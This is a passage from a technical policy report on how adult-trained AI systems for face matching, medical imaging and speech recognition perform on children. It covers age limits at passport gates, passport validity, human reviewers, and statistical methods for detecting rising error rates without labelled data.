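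*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Shin and colleagues that moved the threshold in the opposite direction. The study included children of all ages and also started from an adult threshold of 15. The best thresholds were 14 for consolidation, 11 for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) and 6 for fluid around the lung. In children aged two and under, the lower threshold raised sensitivity for pneumothorax only from 50% to 60%. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the German threshold covers all findings together, including those that the thymus can mimic. But a hospital can't simply copy a "child threshold" from one study.

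### Missed nodules and the effect of retraining

Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of adult-trained imaging software on children, and all but two reported worse performance. Performance fell most in children aged two and under. In Shin and colleagues' earlier study of the Lunit program, this age group accounted for 81.5% of the wrong diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues excluded children under two, so their results probably overstate how well the program works on children of all ages.

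The kind of error depends on the task. Software that searches CT scans for lung nodules, which are small round growths, mostly fails on children by missing them. The review gives results for two such detectors:

| Detector | Nodules found in adults | Nodules found in children |
|---|---|---|
| MONAI | 95.5% | 53.1% |
| FlyerScan | 83.9% | 68.4% |

The detector that did better on adults did worse on children, as happened with the face networks tested on the Clarkson schoolchildren. The children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm wide, about half the adults' average of 11.0 mm. Some of the drop may therefore come from nodule size, and detection might also be poor in adults with nodules that small.

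The clearest evidence on retraining comes from software that outlines organs. Researchers score it by how well the software's outline A overlaps an expert's outline B:

Dice score = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues scored how well models outlined organs on CT scans, from 0 for no overlap with the reference outline to 1 for a perfect match. A model trained only on adults' scans scored 0.07 to 0.65 on children up to the age of two, depending on the organ, and 0.80 to 0.92 on adults. A model trained on both children and adults scored 0.79 to 0.97 on children of every age, with no significant loss on adults.

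Older children have less to gain from adapting adult systems. When Candemir and colleagues adapted an adult lung-outlining program to children's lung shapes in 2015, its score rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for children under two, but only from 0.94 to 0.95 for those aged 11 to 18. These results don't show that retraining would fix the Lunit program's false alarms, since diagnosis is a different task and Agarwal and colleagues didn't retrain the program.

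One of the two exceptions in the review, a program that judges whether thyroid nodules on ultrasound are cancerous, did almost as well on children as on adults. Training a system on adults therefore doesn't guarantee that it will fail on children, and only a test can show whether it does for a particular task.

### The ages on a device's label

Few medical AI devices cleared in the United States name children's ages on their labels. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined all 952 entries in the Food and Drug Administration's list as of November 2024. Of these, 42 (4.4%) specified ages between 0 and 17, and five devices were exclusively for children. Of the 948 entries with a statement of intended use, 565 didn't mention age.

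An earlier study, *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024), counted many more devices as labelled for children, 149 of 876 (17.0%). Most of the difference probably comes from labels that cover "all ages" or mention children only in general terms. Zapotoczny and colleagues counted 102 such devices separately, and adding them to the 42 gives 144.

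Even a label that includes children is weak evidence that anyone tested the device on them. For the 149 devices, Brewster and colleagues found the following in the approval documents:

- 28 reported test data that included children.
- 22 reported test data from adults only.
- 99 did not make clear whether the test data included children.

The FDA doesn't require manufacturers to disclose whether they tested on children, and US labelling rules for devices contain no instructions on age. For devices, the FDA also defines paediatric patients as anyone under 22, so a device for people aged 18 and over can qualify as paediatric. Lunit's European minimum age of 14 is more useful than a label that omits age, because a doctor can tell from it that a six-year-old is outside the program's operating range.

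### How a child's voice differs

A general speech recogniser is not a medical device, so regulators do not clear it for particular ages. Most recognisers convert a recording into the strength of the sound at each frequency over time, and a neural network turns that into words. This input differs in several ways between children and adults.

A child's vocal tract, the passage from the vocal cords to the lips, is shorter than an adult's. It behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, which resonates at the frequencies

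Fₙ = (2n − 1) · c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the tube. With c at 350 metres per second, a 17.5 cm adult tract resonates at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz, and a 12.5 cm child's tract at 700, 2,100 and 3,500 Hz. Listeners and recognisers tell vowels apart largely by these resonances, so a child's vowel can resemble a different vowel spoken by an adult. In this simple model, rescaling all the frequencies by one factor would solve the problem, much as enlarging babies' fingerprints by 10% did. Real throats and mouths grow at different rates, so some of the mismatch would remain.

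Higher pitch makes the resonances harder to locate. In vowels, the vocal cords produce sound at multiples of the pitch. A man speaking at 100 Hz produces sound at 400, 500 and 600 Hz, close enough together to reveal a resonance at 500 Hz. A child speaking at 300 Hz produces nothing between 600 and 900 Hz, so a resonance at 700 Hz falls in the gap.

Children's speech is also less regular. Wetstone (2026) points out in *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids* that children are still learning to produce speech sounds and developing the motor skills for it. They may pause in odd places, say "doh-noh" for "don't know", or sound out a word as "th-th-the". A recogniser trained on fluent adults is fitted to different sequences of sounds.

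### Word error rates by age

Researchers measure recognisers by their word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100%. *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, by Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz, gives an example in which a child said "firetruck" and the software wrote "why do not you wear". That is one substitution and four insertions for a single spoken word, a rate of 500%.

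The next table comes from *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (Ying, Shankar and colleagues, 2025). Whisper is OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, and OWSM is an open model that the team fine-tuned on children's speech.

| Recogniser | Ages 4–7 | Ages 8–10 | Ages 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large, as released | 43.9% | 13.4% | 18.6% |
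| OWSM, fine-tuned on children | 9.0% | 7.3% | 1.8% |

The high error rate for the youngest children fits the pattern found in faces. The rise in Whisper's errors after age 10 is odd, and Ying and colleagues suspect that its undisclosed training data is the cause. A simpler explanation may be the choice of recordings. Many of the recordings of 8- to 10-year-olds came from a collection called MyST, from which the team had removed any that a version of Whisper got more than half wrong. This would have lowered Whisper's error rate for that age group alone. *KIRA* (Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues, 2026) measured an error rate of 38.1% for a newer Whisper model on MyST, though with a different selection of recordings.

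Comparing children and adults in the same recordings avoids some of these problems. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a Whisper-based system with error rates of 12% on adults and 18% on children aged 3 to 5. On recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes, the rates were 30% to 37% for adults and 21% to 111% for children, highest for the youngest. Poor recordings therefore explain some of the errors, but very young speakers are harder to transcribe even under the same conditions.

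Fine-tuning now makes speech recognition much more accurate for children at low cost. In a competition that ended in April 2026, the winners used more than 515 hours of children's speech to halve the error rates of Whisper and of a version already adapted to children. Flasterstein and colleagues put the computing cost of the best solutions at $50 to $250. The organiser then retrained the winning approaches on more data, and the resulting model had error rates of 31% at ages 3 to 4, 11% at 5 to 7, 10% at 8 to 11 and 5% at 12 and over, according to DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti*.

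A similar age gap remained after fine-tuning in Bambara, a language of Mali. In *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026), the error rate for children under 10 fell from 56% to 29%, which was still well above the rate for older children. The team's reading app received positive feedback in trials at schools in Bamako, but all the readers were aged 10 or older, so the feedback doesn't cover the children for whom the recogniser works worst.

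Speaker recognition resembles face matching more than transcription does. Ying and colleagues trained a network on children's voices and measured an equal error rate of 13.2% at ages 4 to 7, 4.4% at 8 to 10 and 3.7% at 11 to 15. Training on children did not remove the difference between age groups, although the youngest group was also the smallest in the training data.

### Five differences in use

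Errors are most common among the youngest children in all three kinds of system, but the circumstances in which people use them differ.

| | Face matching | Medical imaging | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person's age known? | Yes with a passport, often not in a police search | Yes, from the patient's record | Yes in a school, often not on a phone |
| Does the right answer later become known? | Often after a rejection, rarely after a false match | Often, from further tests or the course of the illness | At once if the text is known, otherwise only if somebody listens |
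| Does the system compare people with their own past? | Yes | Not in the systems described here | Not for transcription |
| Are errors visible? | Rejections are, false matches usually are not | False alarms are if a doctor checks them, misses are easier to overlook | Usually, to anyone who heard the child and can read the transcript |
| Can a human take over? | Yes, but with the same old photo | Yes, a radiologist | Yes, a teacher or other listener |

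Face matching compares a person with their own past, and this has the largest consequences. A six-year-old who is too young for an X-ray program will eventually be old enough for it. But as the same child grows, their face looks less like the reference photo, so matching gets worse until someone takes a new picture.

Errors are easiest to catch when children read aloud, because the software can compare its transcript with the text. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, used this comparison to pick out recordings that Dutch children had read correctly. The method selected 42.0% of the recordings in one collection and 18.1% in another, and at least 98.3% of those selected were correct. A person still has to listen to the rest, because a mismatch can be the child's mistake or the software's.

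That ambiguity matters when a school screens children for reading difficulties. Dong and colleagues built a screening tool around the speech recogniser Parakeet. Their fine-tuning reduced Parakeet's error rate on MyST from 13.88% to 8.84%. At that rate, a child who read 100 words perfectly might appear to have made as many as nine mistakes. The adult running the test sees the results and can check them against what the child said, but the team has not yet evaluated the tool in classrooms.

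A human can correct a system's error only if the case reaches them. A radiologist who reads every X-ray can catch what the software misses, but if the software also decides which X-rays the radiologist reads first, an error can delay that check. Laborie and colleagues cite a 2022 warning from American radiologists that adult-trained triage tools could push children with important findings down the queue.

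## Age limits, short-lived documents and human checks

Agencies that use face matching on children rarely retrain the software. Instead, they can refuse to run it on the youngest children, require newer photos, or have a person check the result. Each measure relies on a number or a judgement about growth, and there is often little evidence to support it.

### Minimum ages at six agencies

Before testing any algorithms, Michalski asked staff at six agencies, most of them Australian, which ages they compared and which ages their work required.

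| Agency | Type of work | Youngest age compared | Ages its work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Processing documents | 6 | All |
| B | Processing documents | 12 | All |
| C | Access control | 10 | All |
| D | Investigation | 12 | All |
| E | Investigation | No minimum | All |
| F | Investigation | No minimum | 0–17 |

Staff based the limits on experience, not measurement. One practitioner said that "all babies look alike". Agency A set its limit at six because a younger child's earlier photo might show a baby, and it relied on other information for those children. Agencies E and F compared photos of even the youngest children, but they used forensic examiners. Examiners at Agency E could spend several hours on one comparison.

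Published advice also had a weak basis. A 2015 report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC suggested not using face recognition on children under five. Michalski traced this recommendation to a software vendor's FAQ page that was more than 13 years old and no longer online.

In Michalski's tests, error rates fall gradually as children get older, so there is no age at which matching suddenly becomes reliable. An age limit of 6, 10 or 12 could be reasonable, depending on how many errors an agency will accept.

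A minimum age for using the gate also doesn't account for the age of the photo. With Michalski's best algorithm, a nine-year-old with a photo from age eight had a 5.4% chance of being wrongly rejected, while an 11-year-old with a photo from age six had a 15.4% chance. A minimum age of ten would exclude the nine-year-old and admit the 11-year-old, even though the nine-year-old is easier to match.

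### Passport gates in the United Kingdom

On 8 July 2026, the UK lowered the minimum age for its automated passport gates from ten to eight. According to the government's *8 and 9-year-olds now eligible to use eGates* (2026), children must also be at least 120 cm tall and travel with an adult. About 1.5 million more children a year can now use the gates.

The government has published no accuracy figures to support the new limit. In the House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026), the minister said that testing was under way but "I will not reveal the results". He pointed out that Australia lets children use its gates from age seven and Singapore from age six, but these examples don't show how often the gates make mistakes.

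British children's passports last five years, so an eight-year-old may arrive with a photo taken at three. The Clarkson results suggest that lowering the gates' age limit need not cause many more wrong rejections, because over gaps of about five years MagFace did almost equally well on photos taken at ages 3 to 5 and 5.5 to 7. False matches are a greater concern, because at the adult threshold Michalski's algorithm C had a false match rate (FMR) about one and a half times as high for photos taken at four as for photos taken at six, over gaps of both three and five years. The gates' own algorithm may do much better, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

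Some likely impostor pairs are also harder to tell apart than the ones in those tests. If a parent hands the passports to the wrong children, for example, the gate must distinguish between siblings.

The old limit also inconvenienced families, because a family with one nine-year-old had to queue for an officer or split up. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order* (2026), the Home Office expects the change to shorten queues modestly, mainly in the school holidays. It also acknowledges that less contact between officers and children creates a safeguarding risk, and that it is uncertain how reliably younger children will use the gates. It held no public consultation but plans to review the change every year.

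### Photographs at any age in the United States and the EU

Since 26 December 2025, US officials have been allowed to photograph any foreign traveller on entry or exit, including children under 14 and people over 79, who were previously exempt. Those two groups remain exempt from fingerprinting at ports of entry. For flights, a facial comparison system compares each traveller's live photo with photos of the people expected on board, which come from passport and visa applications or earlier border inspections.

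Some members of the public asked the government to set a minimum accuracy rate consistent across demographic groups. In the Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), the department replied that its exit system must correctly accept at least 97% of "in-scope" travellers, with a false acceptance rate of at most 0.1%. But it defines "in-scope" by the earlier regulations, which exempted children under 14, so the target does not cover the children whom the new rule adds.

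Michalski's results show why that omission matters. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the best algorithm of 2017 would have reached 97% for photos taken at age 12 only if the photos were about a year old, and it fell short of 97% at every younger age tested. Current algorithms are more accurate, but a system could still meet the target for adults and miss it badly for six-year-olds.

The Department of Homeland Security also agreed with supporters that the rule would protect children from traffickers. That protection depends on the system detecting when a child travels on another child's document, so the relevant evidence is the false acceptance rate for children.

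The EU's Entry/Exit System, which replaces passport stamps for visitors from outside the EU, takes photos of children of all ages but no fingerprints from those under 12. Adults can later confirm their identity with either, but children under 12 can use only their face. A 2024 regulation sets a minimum age of six for both photos and fingerprints in Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers and irregular migrants. Eurodac previously took only fingerprints, with a minimum age of 14.

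Rules that exempt young children from fingerprints but not from photographs probably do so because taking a photo is easier and feels less intrusive. Growth is a less likely reason, since it disturbs face matching more than fingerprint matching.

### How long a child's photo stays usable

In Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States and the UK, passports last five years for children under 16 and ten years for adults. Michalski tested what would happen if children's passports also lasted ten years by comparing photo pairs less than five years apart with pairs five to ten years apart.

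For children first photographed at 11 to 15, the best algorithm's false non-match rate (FNMR) rose from 4.0% in the first half of a ten-year passport's life to 5.9% in the second, at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. Michalski concluded that the results did not support a longer validity period. However, if people used their passports equally often throughout the ten years, the average FNMR would be about 5%, so the extension would raise this age group's FNMR by only about one percentage point.

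Among children first photographed before the age of five, FNMR was 61.8% for the shorter gaps and 59.0% for the longer ones. The two rates are probably this close because of the threshold, not because renewal makes no difference. At short gaps, babies produce so many false matches that the whole group needs a very strict threshold, which also rejects many older children. At longer gaps the threshold can be lower. With a separate threshold for each age and gap, the same algorithm wrongly rejected only 22.4% of four-year-olds after three years.

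Those separate results roughly indicate how long a photo could remain valid if an agency accepted an FNMR of up to 10%.

| Age in photo | Longest tested gap with FNMR below 10% |
|---|---|
| 4 | None |
| 6 | 1 year |
| 8 | 3 years |
| 10 | 5 years |
| 12 | 7 years |
| 14 | 10 years |

*Michalski's best algorithm at an FMR of 0.1%. The tested gaps were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 years.*

On this evidence, a five-year passport is about right for a ten-year-old, too long for a younger child and unnecessarily short for a 14-year-old. The Clarkson results suggest a more uniform rule, because MagFace's accuracy depended little on the child's age in the first photo and fell seriously only after about four years. Part of the difference comes from the Clarkson team's use of one threshold for all ages, which is more lenient towards young children. Both sets of results would support a three- or four-year passport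 for children of about eight, but they differ for four-year-olds.

When documents expire sooner, families pay more fees and attend more appointments, and governments store more photographs of children. The US Department of Homeland Security can keep some biometric records for up to 75 years.

Renewal is also an opportunity for fraud. Michalski cites an account of traffickers who buy expired passports of children who resemble the child they want to move, then apply for renewal with a new photo of the trafficked child. The passport office has to notice the substitution by comparing that photo with one that is at least five years old. Shorter validity would make each comparison easier but give the office more renewals to check.

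### India's compulsory updates

India's Aadhaar identity system requires children to provide new biometrics at 5 and again at 15. Younger children give only a photograph, so at the first update there are no earlier fingerprints or iris scans to compare with the new ones.

A ten-year interval is far too long for face matching. Even Michalski's best algorithm wrongly rejected almost a third of children first photographed at six when it compared their faces ten years later. The interval is more defensible for Aadhaar because it can also use fingerprints and irises, but the face results don't support the choice of ages 5 and 15.

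Many children have missed a biometric update to their Aadhaar records. In September 2025, Government of Goa (2025) reported that about 170 million records were awaiting one. Two months earlier, *UIDAI To Begin Biometric Updates For Children Via Schools* (Yadav, 2025) reported that more than 70 million children had not completed the update due after their fifth birthday.

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) then began sending teams into schools. By February 2026 they had completed more than 10 million updates in 83,000 schools, according to UIDAI (2026). LatestLY's *Aadhaar Update Drive* reports about 13 million more at enrolment centres over the same period. Together these updates equal about 14% of the backlog, although more children kept reaching 5 or 15. Vikaspedia's *MBU is free between the ages of 5-17 years* gives a later count of over 20 million updates in about 160,000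 schools. UIDAI waived the fee for ages 7 to 15 for a year from October 2025. Updates at 5 to 7 and 15 to 17 were already free.

Children who miss an update may have trouble claiming benefits or registering for university entrance exams. If the first update is still missing after the age of seven, UIDAI may deactivate the child's number, according to Nagaland Post's *Govt urges Aadhaar biometric update for kids aged 5–7*. The rule is meant to keep records accurate, but it can exclude children whose parents never heard of it or couldn't reach a centre.

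### How well trained people compare children's faces

When software can't match a child, agencies usually turn to a person. Michalski, Heyer and Semmler (2019), in *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children*, tested 120 practitioners at a government agency. Their jobs involved comparing faces, and their experience ranged from one month to 36 years.

The team chose 23,760 pairs of passport-style photos, covering every age from 0 to 17 and gaps of up to ten years. Half of the pairs showed the same child. For each of the others, a Cognitec algorithm searched the agency's database for the 30 most similar photos of other people, and the team used the first one that met its requirements for image quality and similar appearance. Each practitioner judged 198 pairs, with no time limit.

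Practitioners were right on 87% of genuine pairs and 77% of impostor pairs. The impostors were deliberately difficult lookalikes, so the 23% wrongly accepted can't be compared directly with the software's false match rates.

The thesis groups the same results by age and time gap:

| Age in earlier photo | Genuine pairs, gap under 5 years | Genuine pairs, 5–10 years | Impostor pairs, under 5 years | Impostor pairs, 5–10 years |
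|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 82% | 81% | 73% | 62% |
| 5–10 | 88% | 86% | 85% | 75% |
| 11–15 | 92% | 89% | 85% | 78% |

*Share of correct answers. The figures for genuine pairs are calculated from the overall and impostor results.*

Accuracy was lower for younger children even when the two photos were taken less than a year apart. With pairs of baby photos that close in time, practitioners were right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In an earlier test, practitioners from the thesis research scored 74% on children and 92% on adults.

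People without training may do little better than guess. Michalski and colleagues cite a study in which novices scored 56% when both photos showed babies and 52% when one showed a baby and the other a child of four or five, although the photos were cropped and in black and white. This matters at American airports, where an airline's gate agent may do the manual check on departing passengers.

A human checker who wrongly rejects someone can do serious harm. Michalski recounts how French police detained a six-year-old girl in 2015 because they thought she didn't look like her passport photo. She had all the necessary documents, and her mother, who had come to meet her at the airport, waited three days.

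### Whether a person is an independent check

A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose software wrongly accepts 1% of impostor pairs and a person wrongly accepts 5% of the same pairs. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.05% of impostor pairs would pass both checks. But if the person accepted a quarter of the pairs the software wrongly accepted, 0.25% would pass both, five times as many.

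The practitioner experiment is closer to the second situation, because an algorithm picked the lookalikes. Its 23% error rate is a fairly good guide to how people handle the software's mistakes, but a poor one to how they handle random strangers. The experiment doesn't prove that people and software fail on the same faces, since the team didn't test the practitioners on randomly chosen impostors. Adding such pairs, matched for age and time gap, would show how much the errors overlap.

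Some overlap is likely, because practitioners and the software work with the same outdated photo and both learn mainly from adult faces. When practitioners were asked how they decided, 31% mentioned the nose, which changes considerably between ages one and six and takes on its adult form only at about eight. Others looked for freckles and moles, which can appear between photos. Just over half used the ears, which are more stable. Ears could give people some information that the software lacks, since a tightly cropped image may cut them off, but photos of babies often don't show them.

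As the gap between photos grows, software with a fixed threshold wrongly rejects more genuine pairs and wrongly accepts fewer impostors. The practitioners' results on genuine pairs hardly changed, but they accepted more impostors, especially at gaps of more than seven years. Michalski and colleagues suggest that practitioners expect a child's face to change and so excuse differences that should make them suspicious. The practitioners' accuracy fell but their confidence barely did, which makes them less likely to ask a colleague for help.

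The order of the checks therefore matters. In a police search, a person reviews the candidates that the software has found. In the earlier example of a seven-year-old with a photo from age four, the software returned about 130 false candidates among 10,000 children. If reviewers performed as they did on photos taken before age five with gaps under five years, they would still accept about 35 of these and have roughly an 18% chance of dismissing the right child. They would probably accept fewer false candidates in practice, because most would be less convincing lookalikes.

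At a passport gate, an officer usually steps in after the software has rejected someone. This helps most genuine children, but it also gives an impostor a second chance. In the experiment, when the child was photographed at age 5 to 10 and the photo was less than five years old, practitioners accepted 88% of genuine pairs and 15% of lookalikes. Half the pairs in the experiment were impostors, whereas almost everyone at a border is genuine, so officers there may be even more willing to accept a match.

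Officers are a more independent safeguard when they use information other than the face. They can question the adult, check the documents and notice a frightened child. The UK minister told the House of Lords that officers near the gates are trained to detect suspicious behaviour. But if the gate accepts a child, the child no longer has to speak to an officer, so a trafficker who gives the child a lookalike's passport may avoid the questions most likely to reveal the crime.

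## Noticing the failure while a system is in use

Nobody records whether a passport gate opened or stayed shut correctly, so the agency running it can't simply count the mistakes. Some kinds of mistake are also much easier to notice than others.

### Errors that people report and errors that nobody sees

If a passport gate wrongly rejects a child, staff learn of it at once because the family complains or goes to an officer. But nobody involved has a reason to report it when the gate accepts a child using someone else's passport.

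At a border, the share of travellers the gate rejects is almost as informative as labelled data. If a share q of travellers are impostors, the gate rejects

R = (1 − q) · FNMR + q · (1 − FMR)

With one impostor in 10,000, a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 10% and a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, the rejection rate R is 10.01%. The agency can therefore use R as an estimate of FNMR, provided that impostors are in fact rare.

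The agency can find false matches by comparing each child's live photo with other children's passport photos, since it knows that these show different people. Rechecking accepted travellers would find almost none, because on the same figures only about one in 900,000 is an impostor.

Suppose 200 children aged 8 to 17 use the gates each day, spread evenly over ten ages and both sexes. A month's photos would give about 90,000 impostor pairs for each combination of age and sex, enough to produce about 90 false matches at an FMR of 0.1%. Comparing only photos from the same day and then deleting them would protect the children's privacy better, but would give just 2,700 pairs per combination over the month. Both methods would understate the risk from deliberately chosen lookalikes.

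### How an average hides the children

Suppose that adults have an FNMR of 1% and children one of 10%. The overall rate depends heavily on how many children are travelling.

| Situation | Children's share of travellers | Children's FNMR | Overall FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term time | 2% | 10% | 1.18% |
| School holidays | 6% | 10% | 1.54% |
| Term time, after children's FNMR doubles | 2% | 20% | 1.38% |

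An alarm set at an average rejection rate of 1.5% would go off in the holidays, although the software works as before. It would stay silent in term time even if the gate started rejecting one child in five. Changing the limit wouldn't help, because the holidays raise the average more than the real failure does.

Counting children separately solves most of the problem. If 10,000 people use the gates in a day and everyone has an FNMR of 1%, the gates should reject 100 people, give or take 10. The 118 rejections in the term-time example could have happened by chance. But the gates should reject about two of the 200 children, and they reject 20, which would almost never happen by chance.

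An average over all children can hide failures too, such as those of eight-year-olds with five-year-old photos. A passport gives the date of birth, and its date of issue shows roughly how old the photo is, so the agency can count rejections by age and time gap. With 20 such groups, each would contain only ten children a day, or 300 a month. A group that size would have about three rejections a month at an FNMR of 1% and 30 at 10%. The agency should also require stronger evidence before raising an alarm for any one group, because monitoring 20 groups separately produces more false alarms than monitoring one.

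### Testing whether the data have changed

When outcomes are unknown, an agency can at least tell whether new data differ from old. A two-sample test compares a recent sample with one from a period when the system worked well, and checks whether they differ more than chance would explain.

For similarity scores, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = maximum over s of | F_old(s) − F_new(s) |

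F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. In the invented curves from the start of the report, genuine pairs averaged 0.70 for adults and 0.45 for children who had grown. Comparing the adults' scores with these children's scores gives a D of 0.70, but if the children make up only 2% of the new sample, D falls to 0.014. With 10,000 scores in each sample, D exceeds 0.019 by chance one time in 20, so the test would probably miss the children. Testing the scores of 200 such children separately would easily detect the difference.

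An embedding contains hundreds of numbers, so it needs a different statistic. Gretton and colleagues set out a widely used one, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are old embeddings and y and y′ are new ones. The function k measures closeness, and is often exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is near 1 for similar embeddings and near 0 for distant ones. If nothing has changed, old and new embeddings are as close to each other as to others in their own sample, and the total is near zero. To set the alarm threshold, the agency pools the two samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates MMD for each split. It raises the alarm if the original value is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones.

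Whether a test detects a shift depends on which data it uses. If a government extended children's passports from five to ten years, the live photos at the gate would look the same as before, but the passport photos would be older, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) would rise. A test on the live photos alone would miss this, while a test on the match scores could detect it.

These tests also raise false alarms. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tried 15 existing detectors on 14 shifts in data such as hospital records and photographs. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. MMD raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmful shifts, but also on five of the seven harmless ones, including a set of income data on which the model had become 9.4 points more accurate. The team's own method was better at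 catching harmful shifts while avoiding false alarms, but it still gave false alarms almost every time on one set of bank data. None of the 14 shifts involved face matching.

### The length of a MagFace embedding

MagFace, the network used on the Clarkson schoolchildren, has a built-in warning signal. Face matching usually compares only the directions of two embeddings, but in *MagFace*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) designed the training so that length is informative too. Training rewards long embeddings but also makes them harder to classify correctly, so the network learns to produce long embeddings for faces that are easy to recognise and short ones for blurred or badly lit faces. An agency could record the lengths each day and investigate if the share of short ones rises.

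Checking embedding length would catch a dirty lens or a child who keeps moving. It could easily miss growth, because each length is computed from a single photo and growth shows up only when two photos are compared. Sharp photos of the same girl at six and 16 may both have long embeddings and still not match. Good image quality also doesn't rule out false matches, which NIST finds even in pristine images.

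### Estimating errors from confidence

Other methods estimate the error rate itself. The simplest one averages the probabilities that a system assigns to its answers being right. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that this average tends to be higher than the true accuracy on new data. The paper suggests using the drop in average confidence between old and new data to estimate the loss of accuracy.

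Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a method called average thresholded confidence. For a gate used only by genuine travellers, confidence could be the distance between a score and the gate's threshold. The method would then work as follows:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled pairs of adults. In the invented curves it is 0.06%.
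2. Find the distance within which the same share of adult scores lies. Here, 0.06% of them are within 0.0165 of the threshold.
3. Count the share of new scores within that distance. This is the estimated error rate.

For the children who had grown, the method estimates an error rate of 5.5%, less than half the true rate of 12%. About four in five of the wrongly rejected children score so far below the threshold that the method counts their rejections as confident and correct. The jump in the estimate from 0.06% to 5.5% would still be a useful warning.

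Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across several collections of images and text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, point out that such estimates, which rely only on a model's own outputs, become less reliable once the data shift. They instead measure how far the model agrees with a second, general-purpose model. A second face matcher would help less, because it would probably share many of the first one's errors on children.

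Estimating the error rate precisely enough is also a problem. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), the better method's estimates were mostly within ten percentage points of the true error rate. That may be good enough for a radar detector that often makes mistakes, but a border agency needs to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 2%.

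### Separating genuine pairs from impostors without labels

Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues, in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition*, developed a method specifically for the low error rates of face matching. It treats a collection of unlabelled scores as a mixture of two curves:

p(s) = (1 − π) · p₀(s) + π · p₁(s)

The curve p₀ describes the scores of impostor pairs, p₁ describes those of genuine pairs, and π is the share of pairs that are genuine. The method finds the curves and share that best fit the scores. FMR is the area of p₀ above the threshold, and FNMR is the area of p₁ below it. The team used curves that can be lopsided and have heavier tails, because ordinary bell curves fit the tails badly.

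The method was tested on a network trained without any African faces. It correctly detected that the network was less accurate on African faces than on faces from other groups, using no information about anyone's identity.

The method should work less well on children who have grown. Their genuine scores move towards the impostor scores, so the method may count some of those genuine scores as impostor scores. It would then underestimate the false non-match rate (FNMR) when growth is causing the most errors.

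Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, searched the web for photos of named celebrities and athletes. They used scores from five commercial services to group the photos found for each name, and assumed that the largest group showed the named person. These automatic labels agreed with 200 hours of hand labelling for 99.5% of the celebrity photos and 97.8% of the athlete photos.

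Knott and colleagues warn against using the method for extreme age differences, because it relies on the services already being accurate. The method also discards names whose photos don't form one clear group, which could remove people whose faces changed a lot between photos.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose the 1,000 travellers who use a gate include five pairs of identical twins whom the software can't tell apart. On Monday everyone carries their own passport and the gate makes no mistakes. On Tuesday the same people return, but each twin carries the other's passport, and the gate makes ten false matches. The photos and scores look the same as on Monday, so no test on them could detect the change.

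The mathematics explains why. The error rate is

error = Σ P(x) · P(the decision on x is wrong, given x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x. Unlabelled data show how often each input occurs, P(x). Whether a decision is wrong depends on the true label, so the second factor requires P(y given x). Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, old labelled data and new unlabelled data can reveal the new accuracy only if further assumptions leave just one possible P(y given x).

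Different assumptions can give very different answers. Suppose an agency has 1,000 labelled pairs, 900 genuine and 100 impostor. The software scores 10% of the genuine pairs and 90% of the impostor pairs below the threshold, so 18% of all scores fall below it and 10% of all decisions are wrong. Later, 30% of new, unlabelled pairs score below the threshold.

| Possible explanation | What the agency assumes has stayed the same | Share of decisions that are wrong |
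|---|---|---|
| More impostors | How genuine and impostor pairs score | 10% |
| More pairs that look doubtful | The probability that a pair on each side of the threshold is genuine | 16% |
| Genuine faces have grown | The share of impostors and how they score | 22% |

All three explanations fit the new scores perfectly, so the agency needs outside knowledge to choose between them, such as the travellers' ages or the results of officers' checks.

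### Changed inputs and rising errors

The inputs can change without a rise in errors, and vice versa. If an airport installs new cameras, the embeddings may shift enough to set off a two-sample test even though the error rate stays the same or falls. With the twins, the error rate rises while the inputs stay the same.

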